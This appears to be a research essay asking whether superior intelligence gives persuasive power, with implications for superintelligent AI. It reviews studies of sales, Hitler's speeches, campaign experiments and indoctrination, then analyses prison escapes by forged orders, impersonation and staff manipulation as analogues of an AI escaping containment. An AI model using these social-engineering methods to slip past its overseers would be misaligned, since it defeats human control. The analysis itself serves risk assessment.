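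This is the most direct evidence here that intelligence helps people sound convincing whether or not they are telling the truth. A fraudster who has to answer an unexpected question needs much the same skill. Dolan (2021), in *New psychology research indicates that bullshitting is sign of intelligence*, adds that people who are good at bullshitting don't necessarily do it often. However, the observers only judged explanations, and a listener who finds an explanation satisfying may still refuse to hand over a password or spend their firm's advertising budget.

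### What a correlation of 0.2 is worth

If intelligence and influence have a linear relationship with a correlation of 0.2, close to the figure for leadership, a person's predicted advantage in influence is 0.2 times their advantage in intelligence, with both measured in standard deviations (SDs). An IQ of 145 is 3 SDs above average, and about one person in 740 scores that high or higher. Someone with that IQ would have a predicted influence 0.6 SD above average, higher than that of about 73% of people.

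So a person with an IQ of 145, one of the highest scores in a small town, would on average be moderately above the middle in influence. Individuals would vary widely around that average, because intelligence explains only 4% of the variation in influence. Compared with someone picked at random, the person with an IQ of 145 would be more influential about two times in three. With the 0.04 correlation for actual sales, the predicted advantage shrinks to 0.12 SD, which would put that person ahead of about 55% of people.

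This is evidence against the idea that exceptionally clever humans can already talk most people into most things. If they could, the cleverest salespeople would sell far more than everyone else.

### Why the line stops at the human range

Predictions for a superintelligence 100 SDs above the human average vary widely depending on the model. Extrapolating from a correlation of 0.2, it would have 20 SDs more influence than the average person, far beyond any human in history. Under Simonton's first model, it would have barely more influence than someone with an IQ of 140, and under his third it would have none, because no human would be within one SD of it. All three models describe ordinary people, and within the ordinary range it is hard to tell which is right.

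The IQ scale also has an upper limit, because scores describe a person's rank among other people. With about eight billion people alive, the top rank corresponds to roughly 6 SDs above the mean, or an IQ of about 195. "100 SDs above average" is therefore no more informative than the IQ of 6,455 that Bostrom imagined.

Sceptics can't extrapolate from the sales correlation either. It predicts that someone 10 SDs below average in intelligence would sell only 0.4 SD less than the average salesperson, but such a person couldn't do the job at all. The correlation is small partly because everyone who sells advertising already has enough intelligence to do it. Small differences between humans, such as those among the human persuaders in the 2026 experiments with AI systems, therefore don't show that a much larger difference would be unimportant.

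Bostrom warns against picturing a superintelligence as an awkward nerd. The same warning applies to picturing it as one of Verbeke's competent jerks, because reading other people is itself a kind of thinking. Verbeke's results suggest that intelligence and social skill each increase the other's effect on sales performance. If that held for someone 3 SDs above average on both, the published coefficients would put their sales performance 2 to 2.6 SDs above average, compared with 0.6 SD in the worked example. But if the two traits are unrelated, only about one person in 550,000 is that high on both, so it is very unlikely that any of the 278 salespeople in the two samples was. In humans the two abilities seem to develop almost separately, but an AI's developers could train it for both, using far more conversations than any salesperson has in a lifetime.

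## Hitler's speeches, election campaigns, recruiters and captors

Unlike the salespeople and managers in those studies, Adolf Hitler was famous for persuasion. People who believe that a great speaker can win over a nation usually mention him first, and the German authorities of the 1920s believed it too. Bavaria banned him from speaking in public in 1925, and many other regional governments followed. While the bans lasted, attendance at Nazi meetings fell and the party did badly in regional elections. Bavaria lifted its ban in March 1927. The Nazis won less than 3% of the vote in 1928 and more than 37% in July 1932.

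But the Great Depression began in the same years, so the party's rise could have had little to do with Hitler's speeches. Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, tried to separate the effect of the speeches from that of the Depression by comparing places where Hitler spoke with similar places where he didn't.

### Votes where Hitler spoke

The two researchers found records of 455 public appearances by Hitler between March 1927 and March 1933, with a total attendance of at least 4.5 million, counting repeat visits separately. They combined these with election results from 1,000 counties and boroughs, and treated a county as visited if its centre was within ten kilometres of a speech.

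Hitler's party preferred to hold his speeches in populous areas and, once he began to travel by plane in April 1932, in areas near an airfield. Since the Nazis tended to do worse in cities, simply comparing visited and unvisited counties would have made it look as if the speeches lost the party votes. Selb and Munzert therefore estimated each county's chance of a visit from its size, its earlier votes and similar facts, and paired each visited county with an unvisited one that had nearly the same chance. They left out the neighbours of visited counties, because people there might have travelled to the speech or heard about it from friends.

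They then compared how much the Nazi vote share changed in the two counties of each pair. Suppose it rose from 18% to 38% in a county where Hitler spoke, and from 15% to 34% in its partner. The first county gained 20 percentage points and the second gained 19, so the estimated effect of the visit is one point. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the share would have risen equally in both counties if Hitler had stayed away.

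Most of the estimated effects were within one point of zero, and hardly any could be distinguished from chance. Visiting a county three or more times worked no better than visiting once. Crowd size made no systematic difference, although crowds ranged from 400 people in a gym to an estimated 100,000 on a sports field in Hamburg.

The exception was the second round of the presidential election in April 1932. An emergency decree had limited the campaign to six days. The incumbent, Paul von Hindenburg, did not campaign himself, while Hitler flew around the country and made 21 appearances. Hitler's vote share rose by about 1.2 percentage points more in the places he visited than in matched places he did not visit, but he lost the election by 16 points.

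That result rests on only 26 pairs of counties. The same method gives a clearly negative effect, about 2.3 points, for the parliamentary election of July 1932, when the Nazis made their greatest gains. If the first estimate proved that Hitler's speeches won votes, the second would prove that they lost votes three months later. More likely, both estimates are partly noise, or the matching failed to account for some difference between the counties.

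A more serious limitation is that the study measures what a visit added in one place, not what the party would have won without Hitler. If his reputation as a speaker made the Nazis more attractive everywhere, visited and unvisited counties would have gained equally and the estimate would be zero. Selb and Munzert think such spillovers were small, because most newspapers were local, the public media were hostile and the party's own national paper sold few copies. But they accept that the speeches may have raised money, brought in members or made the party look energetic.

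### Charisma and circumstances

Hitler was presumably about as good a speaker in 1928 as in 1932, yet his party's share of the vote grew more than twelvefold. Selb and Munzert point to mass unemployment, weak institutions, voters' detachment from the established parties and a lack of support for democracy among the public and the elites. In a Hertie School press release, they concluded that these conditions mattered more than Hitler's charisma.

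Other people with a reputation for irresistible charm also had unusually receptive listeners. Rasputin's influence over the last Russian tsarina came in large part from her belief that he could heal her haemophiliac son, and he had no such influence over the nobles who murdered him.

This doesn't mean that anyone could have taken Hitler's place. Circumstances can be necessary for success without being sufficient, and plenty of other extremist politicians lived through the Depression without coming to power. But if charisma were a fixed power over other people, Hitler's should have brought his party electoral success in 1928 too.

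Control of the radio seems to have mattered more than a visit from Hitler. In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) calculated the strength of the radio signal in each area and compared how the vote changed in areas with better and worse reception. Radio had carried mostly cultural programmes until 1929, when the German government added political news in its own favour and gave the Nazis no airtime. Hitler took over the radio after becoming chancellor on 30 January 1933 and used it heavily in the five weeks before the March election.

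Adena and colleagues estimate that radio reduced the Nazis' vote share in September 1930 and increased it in March 1933, after the Nazis had taken control of broadcasting. They won 18.2% in 1930 and would have won an estimated 22.3% without radio. In 1933 they won 43.9%, against an estimated 41.0% without it. These effects of 4.1 and 2.9 percentage points are larger than nearly all the estimates for Hitler's visits. However, by March 1933 the Nazis were also arresting Communist leaders and attacking their opponents' meetings, so the election was only partly free.

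Once the Nazis were in power, the effect of their broadcasts depended on the listeners. Adena and colleagues studied anti-Semitic letters sent to a Nazi newspaper and early deportations of Jews, most of which followed denunciations by ordinary Germans. Radio increased both, especially in towns whose inhabitants had attacked Jews during the Black Death in the fourteenth century. It reduced both in places with a sizeable Jewish community and no such history. The broadcasts must therefore have changed at least some listeners' minds, sometimes in the opposite direction from what the broadcaster wanted. If they had only told people that they could now denounce their neighbours without being punished, they wouldn't have made anyone less willing to do so.

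### What campaigns achieve

Hitler's apparent success also started the modern study of election campaigns. Paul Lazarsfeld, a refugee scholar in the United States, worried that propagandists could steer the public at will, so he repeatedly interviewed voters in Erie County, Ohio, before the 1940 presidential election. He found that the campaign mostly activated preferences people already had.

Lazarsfeld could only observe voters, but later researchers have run field experiments, in which a real campaign contacts a random selection of voters and leaves others alone. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 American studies with nine of their own. The contacts included letters, phone calls, advertisements and door-to-door canvassing.

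| Type of election and timing of contact | Average effect (pp) | 95% confidence interval (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| General election, last two months | 0.1 | −0.3 to 0.6 |
| General election, earlier, measured immediately | 2.1 | −0.2 to 4.5 |
| General election, earlier, measured later | −0.6 | −2.5 to 1.4 |
| Primary election | 4.5 | −1.4 to 10.4 |
| Vote on a ballot measure | 3.2 | 1.4 to 5.0 |

The first row means that contact near a general election wins over about one voter in 800. Kalla and Broockman regard this as effectively zero. When they added their own experiments and looked only at personal contact, by phone or face to face, the average effect was 0.6 percentage points, and the interval still included zero.

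Campaigns do better in primaries, where members of one party choose their candidate, and in votes on ballot measures, where the public decides directly on a law, than in general elections. Kalla and Broockman attribute this to the lack of a party label for voters to follow. In a general election, most people know which party they prefer, and by the last weeks they have already heard the arguments they care about. The evidence is better for ballot measures, since the interval for the estimated effect in primaries includes zero.

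The canvassers' poor results in general elections were probably due to the situation rather than a lack of skill. Kalla and Broockman ran their nine studies with Working America, a national canvassing organisation. In Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary, its canvassers raised support for their candidate by about 11 points. The following year, the organisation used similar scripts in general elections in several states and on average had no effect that lasted until election day. In Ohio, canvassing in late August raised support for a Senate candidate by about 6 points, but the gain had vanished when the researchers asked the same voters again near the election. Nobody tested the canvassers' intelligence, but their skill can hardly have collapsed between Philadelphia and Ohio.

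Advertisements have similarly small effects. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck's *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential race in 59 experiments on 34,000 people. Each week for 29 weeks in 2016, some participants watched one or two campaign advertisements and others watched one for car insurance, then everyone answered questions about the candidates. On average, an advertisement moved opinions of its target 0.05 points in the intended direction on a five-point scale, equivalent to a little over one point on a scale from 0 to 100. It shifted voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, too little to rule out chance.

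A small average effect could hide big successes and big failures. Coppock and colleagues found little difference in effect between Democrats and Republicans, attacks and praise, early and late advertisements, or states with and without a close race. However, one of the four statistical tests did detect more variation than chance would produce, according to *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*, a list of corrections to the paper. The researchers estimated the standard deviation of the effect on voting at 2 points. If the effects follow a bell curve, about one advertisement in 40 shifts voting intentions by 4.6 points or more, at least for the few minutes before the survey. A persuader who could recognise that advertisement in advance would have a real advantage.

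### Long conversations at the door

Most of these attempts were short or impersonal. In deep canvassing, which is slower, the canvasser asks for the voter's opinion, listens without criticising it, tells a personal story and invites the voter to tell one. Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, tested it in three experiments in which 230 canvassers talked to 6,869 voters in seven parts of the United States.

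The first experiment was about immigrants without legal status. Canvassers used only arguments with some voters, and had the same conversation with others but also exchanged stories. The arguments alone had no detectable effect. With the stories, attitudes towards immigrants improved by 0.08 SD, and the improvement lasted at least four months. Two further experiments, on attitudes towards transgender people, produced effects of 0.08 and 0.04 SD. In the last experiment, canvassers phoned voters instead of visiting them.

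An effect of 0.08 SD would move someone from the 50th percentile of the population to about the 53rd. The change is small, but its persistence is remarkable given how quickly the Ohio canvassers' 6-point effect disappeared. Kalla and Broockman think people resist arguments because giving in would mean admitting a mistake or being pushed around, and that a story from someone who has listened to them is less threatening.

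If this is right, it counts against the idea that a cleverer persuader wins by finding better arguments. Many of the canvassers had little or no experience but were helped by a procedure that an organisation can teach to volunteers. But an AI could learn the procedure too, and would never get tired of listening. Researchers have since tested AI systems against paid canvassers.

### Recruiters and captors

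Religious recruiters sometimes ask for much more than a vote. They ask people to give up their jobs and homes, and in the 1970s many newspapers accused the Unification Church, a movement founded in Korea by Sun Myung Moon, of brainwashing young people into doing so. To test this claim, the British sociologist Eileen Barker followed about a thousand people who had attended the church's residential workshops in the London area in 1979, and she reported the results in *The Making of a Moonie* (1984). The workshops came in stages of increasing length, and many guests dropped out at each stage. About nine in ten never became full-time members, and most of those who joined left within a few years.

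One success in ten is a high rate for such a large request. But the guests had already accepted an invitation to spend a weekend with a religious group, so they were far more receptive than the general public. The series of workshops also filtered the guests, so that by the end the recruiters were talking mainly to people who liked what they heard. An observer who met only this final group would have greatly overestimated the recruiters' power.

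Captors have even more control. In the Korean War of 1950 to 1953, the Chinese army controlled what its American and British prisoners ate, what news they received and whom they could talk to. It made many of them attend political lectures for months. When the war ended, about 4,400 Americans and 1,000 Britons went home, while 21 Americans, or about one in 200, and one Briton refused. Some of those who refused may have feared punishment for collaborating, and most of the 21 Americans later returned.

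Many more prisoners cooperated in smaller ways. Some signed peace petitions, and some captured airmen confessed to dropping germ bombs, then withdrew their confessions after their release. These cases show how much people will do under threat, but they are poor evidence about persuasion, which excludes force. The withdrawn confessions suggest that the airmen never came to believe what they said.

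The camps are important to arguments about AI because the captors had advantages that few chatbots will ever have. They controlled their prisoners' food and company and had months to persuade them. But they lacked superhuman intelligence, so their failure doesn't show that a much cleverer captor would also have failed.

### Why persuasion so often fails

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the French cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that humans evolved to check what they hear, because if they believed everything, speakers would exploit them until listening was no longer worthwhile. People compare a message with what they already believe, and consider whether the speaker is well informed and whose interests the speaker serves. They need a good argument or a trusted source to accept a message that conflicts with their beliefs. On this view, successful propagandists mostly tell people what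 they are already inclined to accept.

The German radio results fit Mercier's account well, since the same broadcasts had opposite effects on listeners with different histories. The failure of campaigns near general elections also fits. The first deep-canvassing experiment fits less well, because Mercier gives good arguments an important role and they had no effect in that experiment. Perhaps people don't trust a stranger on the doorstep enough for an argument to persuade them.

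Even if Mercier is right, a superintelligence might still persuade people. If it knew someone's beliefs in detail, it could choose the message most likely to pass that person's checks, and if it had given reliable advice for years, people would trust it. But his account suggests that it would have to work with what each listener already believes and wants, which would make some requests much harder than others.

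The best reply to all this evidence is that averages hide the few people whose opinions change drastically. If an advertisement moved one viewer in 1,000 from the lowest opinion of a candidate to the highest, the average would rise by 0.004 points on the five-point scale. Coppock and colleagues had a standard error of 0.020, so even their very large study could not have detected this change.

The same is true of Hitler's speeches. An average county had about 41,000 eligible voters. If a speech turned 100 of them into devoted followers, the Nazi vote would rise by about a quarter of a point, which is too little for the county comparison to detect. Yet the party needed such followers to run its meetings and fight in the streets. Its estimated membership grew from about 30,000 in May 1928 to about 655,000 in March 1933, which was still less than 2% of the electorate. Selb and Munzert found no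 systematic difference in party growth between the places Hitler visited and those he didn't over the years after each election. But their samples of the membership files were too small to show what happened immediately after a speech.

Persuaders might use experiments to find the few people they can sway. Early in the 2016 campaign, Working America used them to learn which kinds of voters responded to its canvassers, then concentrated on those voters. The Scholars Strategy Network (2017) reports that in one state this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than choosing voters by polls and intuition. Kalla and Broockman are more cautious about these results, because the later measurements did not come from randomised experiments and the approach worked only in some elections.

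The organisation succeeded through large-scale trial and error, which an AI with high throughput could do easily. Whether a few converts are enough to win power depends on what they can do for the persuader.

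## Prison escapes by false identity and forged orders

The Chinese army controlled nearly everything about the prisoners it wanted to persuade, whereas a prisoner trying to escape has almost no control over the guards, who know exactly what he wants. Even so, some prisoners have got staff to let them out by using a false identity or a forged document, which is a form of social engineering. Three of these escapes have a good public record of what the staff believed and what they failed to check.

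### An email to Wandsworth

In early 2014 Neil Moore was in Wandsworth prison in London, awaiting trial for fraud. He used a smuggled mobile phone to set up a web address that looked like the court service's, with hyphens where the real one had dots. According to the Ilford Recorder, he gave the address and telephone number of the Royal Courts of Justice as his own. He then posed as a senior court clerk and emailed the prison to say that the court had granted him bail. The prison released him on 10 March.

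Nobody at the prison realised Moore had escaped until his solicitors came to see him three days later. Gander (2015), in *Neil Moore*, reported that the message was sent in the name of "Southwalk Crown Court", while the real court is called Southwark. A phone call to the real court would have exposed the forgery. Moore had a change of heart and gave himself up within days, according to The Week's *Con man creates fake email address*. He pleaded guilty to escape and to eight counts of fraud, and went back to prison.

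The court heard that the plot was "ingenious", according to Zeus News' *Wandsworth Prison escapee Neil Moore faked bail email*. It was well prepared, but Moore, who had faked a woman's voice in his earlier frauds, did not have to persuade anyone. Prison staff release people when a court tells them to, and they don't expect reasons. The forged email worked for the same reason that a real order from the head of security would work on the archive guard.

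### A home-made uniform in Arkansas

Grant Hardin had briefly been the police chief of an Arkansas town of about 450 people. By 2025 he was serving long sentences for murder and rape in the state's North Central Unit, where he worked in the kitchen. Over about six months he coloured some prison clothing and an apron black with marker pens, and made a badge from the lid of a can. On 25 May 2025 he walked up to a back gate in this outfit and told the tower guard to open it, and the guard did.

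The state corrections department reviewed the escape and found two main lapses. A kitchen employee had let Hardin onto a loading dock unsupervised, and the tower guard hadn't confirmed Hardin's identity before unlocking the gate. The department fired both employees. Hardin told investigators that nobody had knowingly helped him. Searchers caught him on 6 June, less than two miles from the prison.

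He had also built a ladder out of wooden pallets in case he needed to climb the fence, so he apparently wasn't sure the disguise would work. His years as a police officer had presumably taught him how officers dress and give orders.

### Steven Russell's four escapes

Steven Jay Russell escaped from Texas custody four times between 1992 and 1998 without using violence. He had worked as a policeman in Florida and run his family's produce business before he turned to fraud. Houston Press reporter Steve McVicker covered him for years and recorded many of his failures as well as his successes.

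In May 1992 Russell got hold of civilian clothes and a walkie-talkie in the Harris County Jail in Houston. He tapped on the window of a guard station as if he were a workman, and a guard let him through. Federal agents caught him three days later as he boarded a flight to Mexico, but a magistrate set bail at $20,000. Russell paid it and disappeared until January 1994.

By July 1996 he was in the same jail, charged with embezzling about $800,000 from a company that had hired him as its chief financial officer. A man claiming to be a judge telephoned a clerk and lowered Russell's bail from $900,000 to $45,000. Russell then talked an inexperienced bail bondsman into accepting a cheque, which bounced. Police arrested him in Florida a week later.

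That December, in a maximum-security state prison, he dyed his white uniform green with ink from a felt-tip pen so that it looked like surgical scrubs. A guard took him for a doctor and opened the door. He was free for ten days.

The last escape took far more preparation. According to Out (2009), Russell ate almost nothing for nearly a year, until he looked as though he was dying of AIDS, and he produced a doctor's letter saying that he was. In January 1998 a parole panel agreed to move him to a nursing home. A caller posing as a well-known AIDS specialist then arranged for him to travel to Houston for experimental treatment, and Russell left on 13 March. Someone soon phoned his parole officer to say that Russell was dead.

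Russell's faked death might have gone undetected if he had not started visiting his lover, Phillip Morris, in a Dallas jail. He posed as Morris's lawyer and applied to the US Marshals Service for an identity card in the lawyer's name. The marshals circulated his photograph, and Terry Cobbs, who tracked fugitives for the Texas prisons, recognised a man he thought was in prison. Officers arrested Russell in Florida in early April.

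The state's special prosecutor for prison crimes told the Houston Press that prison doctors had never tested Russell for AIDS and had apparently relied on his word. The university that employed the doctors investigated and concluded that its staff "did nothing wrong". The prison, by contrast, had fired one guard and suspended at least two after the 1996 escape. In 2000, a jury took 13 minutes to convict Russell of that escape and added 99 years to the 45 he was already serving for embezzlement, the Houston Press reported.

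### The lies that people checked

Russell told many lies in those years, and people checked only some of them.

| Russell's story | Who heard it | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workman, 1992 | Jail guard | None | Guard let him out |
| Experienced executive, 1996 | Employer | Called the numbers Russell supplied | Hired him |
| Congressman, 1996 | Houston lawyer | Called the number the caller supplied | Reached the White House |
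| Judge lowering bail, 1996 | Jail clerk | None | Bail fell by 95% |
| Doctor, 1996 | Prison guard | None | Guard let him out |
| Invalid unable to walk, 1997 | Prison and parole officials | Noticed that he could walk | Parole withdrawn |
| Patient dying of AIDS, 1998 | Prison doctors and parole panel | None | Parole granted |
| AIDS specialist, 1998 | Nursing home | None | Russell allowed to travel |
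| Millionaire wanting a loan, 1998 | Bank | Security staff looked into the request | Bank called the FBI |
| FBI agent, 1998 | Hospital | None | Hospital let Russell go |

Investigators believed that Russell made the phone calls himself, though they couldn't prove it in every case. All six of the unchecked stories worked, and three of the four checks exposed him. The fourth failed because the employer called references at numbers Russell had supplied and reached people he had arranged to answer. A proper call-back check would have avoided those numbers. The lawyer also called a number the supposed congressman had given him, but luckily it belonged to someone else.

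Russell was equally clever in all ten cases, so his intelligence can't explain why some lies worked and others didn't. The checks may not fully explain the difference either, since people are more likely to check a story that already sounds wrong. Some failed lies probably also went unrecorded. But the pattern fits the cases of Moore and Hardin, who got out because nobody checked.

People are reluctant to check the identity of someone who claims high rank. In 1996 a man claiming to be a federal judge telephoned Mary Bacon, the Texas judge who had frozen Russell's assets. Prosecutors had warned her that Russell was a master manipulator, but she was still slow to suspect the caller. "You don't ask for his number and say you'll call back," she explained. She realised he was an impostor only when he asked whether criminals with AIDS should get lighter sentences. Guards are in a worse position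 than Bacon, because they usually have no warning and may get into trouble for delaying a real doctor or officer.

### Warnings that arrived too early

The Harris County Jail learned from the bail trick. It put Russell in leg irons whenever he left his cell area and stopped him from using the telephone unsupervised. He tried to escape by joining a maintenance worker in a lift and posing as a cleaner, but staff caught him. He soon accepted a plea bargain with a long sentence. Prosecutors suspected that he wanted to reach a state prison quickly because escape would be easier there.

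The jail warned the state prison system that Russell was a serious escape risk, and he walked out three months later. He had also used the AIDS story before. In 1994 a similar letter persuaded federal prosecutors in Philadelphia to drop a fraud case against him. In February 1997 the Houston Press reported that the telephone number on that letter belonged to a different company and that friends said Russell didn't have AIDS. In November 1997 the parole panel withdrew an earlier parole after discovering that he could walk. In January 1998 the same officials believed much the same AIDS story.

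Some of the people Russell dealt with knew his methods well, but he kept finding others who didn't. So it is misleading to say that he repeatedly outwitted "the Texas authorities", as if they were a single opponent.

### The IQ of 163

Popular accounts of Russell often give him an IQ of 163. *The Master Manipulator*, the Texas Observer's 2003 review of McVicker's book about him, gives this figure without mentioning a test, date or record. The review also warns that Russell supplied nearly all the details in the book. The number may therefore come from Russell, so it is not good evidence of a measured IQ.

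Only about one person in 75,000 scores 163 or higher on an IQ test, and the Wechsler scale, the usual test for adults, did not go that high in the 1990s. Russell could have been very intelligent without such a score. He left school without a diploma, but that proves little either way. A founder of the company he robbed called him its best ever chief financial officer, while another official there said he had "almost no ability to deal with complex asset and equity issues" and got by on personality.

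Reviewers of McVicker's *I Love You Phillip Morris* disagreed about Russell too. Publishers Weekly called him a genius, while Kirkus Reviews objected that a genius wouldn't have kept getting caught. But escaping and avoiding recapture are different skills. Russell was very good at escaping but bad at avoiding recapture, largely because he kept going back to Morris, and the police knew it.

Russell's actions are better evidence of his intelligence. Faking a fatal illness for months took patience and a good understanding of how medical parole works. When the bank called the FBI in 1998, he faked a heart attack and left by ambulance. The agents let him keep his mobile phone, and the hospital then received a call saying that the FBI had made a mistake. Few people would think of that in time. His 1996 disguise is weaker evidence, because Hardin, who had no reputation for genius, escaped in almost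 the same way, using marker pens for his disguise and getting past a guard who didn't ask who he was.

No intelligence scores are publicly known for Moore or Hardin, so these cases can't show how much an extra 15 IQ points would help a prisoner. According to the publisher's note for James Oleson's book *Criminal Genius*, reproduced in Zeringue (2016), offenders have lower average IQ scores than other people, and researchers know little about the crimes of people with high scores. The failure of most prisoners to talk their way out is therefore weak evidence about what exceptionally intelligent people could do.

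### Twenty-six years without an escape

After the 1998 arrest, Texas isolated Russell in a high-security cell and, by his account, moved him to a different one every four days. When a reporter from Out magazine visited ten years later, Russell was alone for 23 hours a day, and a guard watched him through a window during the interview. In 2011 the prison system moved him to the building that houses death row, after another prisoner escaped from a unit of the same design as his.

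Russell never escaped again and stayed in prison until he was paroled in July 2024. When the film about him opened in Houston, he told a television reporter that "anybody can get out of prison if they want to", and McVicker predicted another escape, according to ABC13's *Four-time prison escapee's story makes big screen*.

Isolation probably did much to end Russell's escapes, since it took away the telephone, the spare clothing and the contact with unsuspecting staff that he had relied on. But in HuffPost's *Jim Carrey Made A Movie About Me* (2018), he wrote that he had stopped trying to escape because of his daughter. By then he also needed a wheelchair outside his cell and hoped for parole. It is impossible to tell from one case how much each of these factors mattered.

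The state's new caution also delayed a legitimate request. In 1999 federal prosecutors wanted Russell for trial and sent a genuine warrant signed by a federal judge, but they needed three days to convince Texas officials that it wasn't another of his tricks, the Houston Press reported. Officials who have learned to distrust a persuader will sometimes reject true messages too. Texas could accept that, and could keep Russell in near-total isolation, because it didn't need him to do anything. A company that builds an AI wants to use it, so it would lose much more from this kind of security.

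### Stories told by the con artists themselves

Only the last two of Russell's four escapes fell on Friday the 13th, though he is supposed to have made all four on that date. The Houston Press repeated this claim several times, but had originally dated the first escape to 15 May 1992. The second was on 13 July 1996, a Saturday. ABC13 moved the first escape to December 1993 and said Russell ran straight back to Morris, whom he had not yet met.

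Some of the confusion comes from Russell himself. In 1997 he insisted that someone else had made the call lowering his bail, but he later recited to ABC13 what he had said on the phone while posing as the judge. In 2018 he claimed to have spent more than 22 years in solitary confinement, although only about 20 years had passed since his final arrest. McVicker said he had never caught Russell in a lie, but this is weak evidence of Russell's honesty because most of the people who could have contradicted him refused to talk.

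Records contradict much of Frank Abagnale's story. In *Catch Me If You Can* (1980), which Steven Spielberg made into a film, he claims to have passed as an airline pilot, a doctor and a lawyer while still a teenager, and to have cashed $2.5 million in bad cheques. Records show that he was in a New York prison between the ages of 17 and 20, when he was supposedly doing much of this. His documented crimes were mostly petty theft and small-scale cheque fraud. The forged airline cheques that led to his federal conviction came to less than $1,500.

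The book also includes a prison escape, in which Abagnale convinces the guards of a federal detention centre that he is an undercover inspector. The escape in the records was from a county jail in Georgia, and the police caught him four days later. Anyone who took the book as evidence would conclude that a gifted teenager could talk his way past almost any institution. Abagnale did persuade millions of people that his story was true, but they risked nothing by believing it, and few had any reason to check.

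## Prison escapes with help from staff, and how rare escapes are

The 2015 escape from Clinton Correctional Facility, a maximum-security prison in northern New York, is a better test of persuasion in the strict sense than Russell's and Hardin's escapes, because Joyce Mitchell knew she was helping two murderers. The guards who opened doors for Russell and Hardin thought they were letting out a doctor or a colleague.

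### Mitchell and Palmer

Mitchell was a civilian who ran a prison tailor shop where Richard Matt and David Sweat worked. Her confession, set out in CNN's *Ex-prison worker Joyce Mitchell’s confession* (2015), begins with very small favours. Matt talked to her every day and, she said, "made me feel special". Within a month he asked her to phone his daughter to find out whether a painting had arrived, and she did, although she knew it was against the rules. In November she asked Matt to paint her children as a present for her husband Lyle, who also worked at the prison, and agreed to buy Matt boxing gloves in return. He also got two pairs of glasses with lights on them, supposedly so that he and Sweat could paint at night.

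Early in 2015 she smuggled in hacksaw blades. Matt first said he needed tools to make picture frames. He later told her that he and Sweat had cut holes in their cell walls, and she kept helping. Under the final plan, she would drug her husband, meet the two men outside the prison with a car and a shotgun, and drive them to her home, where Matt would kill her husband.

Mitchell also said that Matt forced her to perform a sexual act in April, and that she kept quiet because she feared for her husband. But Matt's cell wall already had a hole in it in March, so that assault can't explain why she brought in the first blades. It is also unclear who was leading whom. Sweat and Mitchell both had reasons to shift the blame. He told investigators that she wanted her husband dead, while she said it was Matt's idea, according to Global News' *How two convicted killers escaped from a New York prison*.

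Gene Palmer, an officer with more than 27 years at the prison, did smaller favours for Matt and Sweat. *Arrested prison guard denies knowing of inmates' escape plot* (Ghosh, 2015) reported that Matt gave him paintings and information about other prisoners' activities. Palmer supplied paint, lent Sweat pliers and a screwdriver four times, and let him alter the wiring on a catwalk that the two men later used to escape. A week before the escape, he brought Matt a pound of frozen ground beef from Mitchell, who had been hiding tools in meat. Investigators had no proof that Palmer knew about the hidden tools.

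Palmer didn't need much persuading. In a radio interview 15 years earlier, he had described trading favours with prisoners, according to ABC News' *Guard's Interview Reveals Details About Inner Workings of NY Prison* (2015). His lawyer said officers commonly built trust with prisoners, who sometimes warned them of stabbings and gang activity.

### More than 400 missed checks

The plan should have failed even with two helpers. New York's Inspector General, Catherine Leahy Scott, questioned more than 170 witnesses and published a report on the escape in June 2016. Sweat had left his cell on 85 nights to look for a way out and cut through the walls and pipes. Officers should have made more than 400 checks during those nights, and any one of them would have exposed him if done properly, the television station WTSP reported.

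Officers at the front gate did not search Mitchell's bag. On 21 March other officers searched Matt's cell, which measured about 48 square feet, and missed an 18½-by-14½-inch hole in its back wall, according to WAMC's *Inspector General Releases Scathing Report On Prison Escape* (2016). The prison had also stopped inspecting its tunnels regularly. Officials had by February begun to look into Mitchell's relationship with Sweat, but did not interview the relevant witnesses.

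If officers had done only one check in 100 properly, at random, Sweat would have had about a 2% chance (0.99^400) of getting through 400 checks unnoticed. So either the officers almost never checked properly, or Sweat knew when they wouldn't. There is some evidence that he knew. Prison Legal News' *New York Prison Scrutinized, Employees Charged Following High-profile Escape* reports that the two men picked a night when the officer on duty was one who skipped his late rounds. Noticing this may have taken intelligence, but nobody had to persuade the officers to neglect their work.

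The plan failed at the point where it depended on Mitchell. On the night of 5 June she had a panic attack and went to hospital instead of the meeting place. In her confession she said she loved her husband and could not go through with it. Three months later she said in a television interview that she had never intended to turn up and that the men would have killed her (Los Angeles Times, *Ex-prison worker*, 2015). She admitted lying in her first police interview, so neither version is certain.

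After months of giving Mitchell attention, Matt and Sweat got the tools from her but not the getaway car. They hid in the woods for three weeks, until a border agent shot Matt dead and a state trooper shot and captured Sweat. Mitchell's withdrawal led to their capture, but it came too late to undo her earlier help, for which a judge sentenced her to two years and four months to seven years in prison.

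New York then installed cameras and metal detectors and began to search cells more thoroughly. Yet in 2017 another civilian in Clinton's tailor shop, Denise Prell, exchanged love letters with a prisoner and smuggled in beef jerky, sweets and cash, according to Buffalo Toronto Public Media's *Inspector General finds persistent security lapses at Clinton-Dannemora, other state prisons* (2018). The prison system had earlier chosen Prell to advise the actress who played Mitchell in a television series about the escape, so she almost certainly knew how such a relationship could end. This time an officer noticed her acting strangely, and the police arrested her.

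### A supervisor with the key

As assistant director of corrections at a county jail in Alabama, Vicky White could get an inmate out in one morning, while Matt and Sweat's escape took 85 nights. On 29 April 2022 she told colleagues that she was taking Casey White, who was not related to her, to the courthouse for a mental health evaluation. He was serving 75 years for attempted murder and other crimes, and was awaiting trial for murder. The two walked out and drove away. No evaluation had been scheduled, and jail policy forbade her to escort him alone, according to CBS News' *Corrections official Vicky White was in phone contact with fugitive murder suspect*.

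They had been in contact for up to two years. The Associated Press reported that they had 949 phone calls while he was in a state prison, and investigators later put the total at about 1,100, or more than one a day. The sheriff's staff were still working through the recordings after the escape. She had also sold her house and bought a car and camping gear. When police caught up with them after 11 days, she shot herself.

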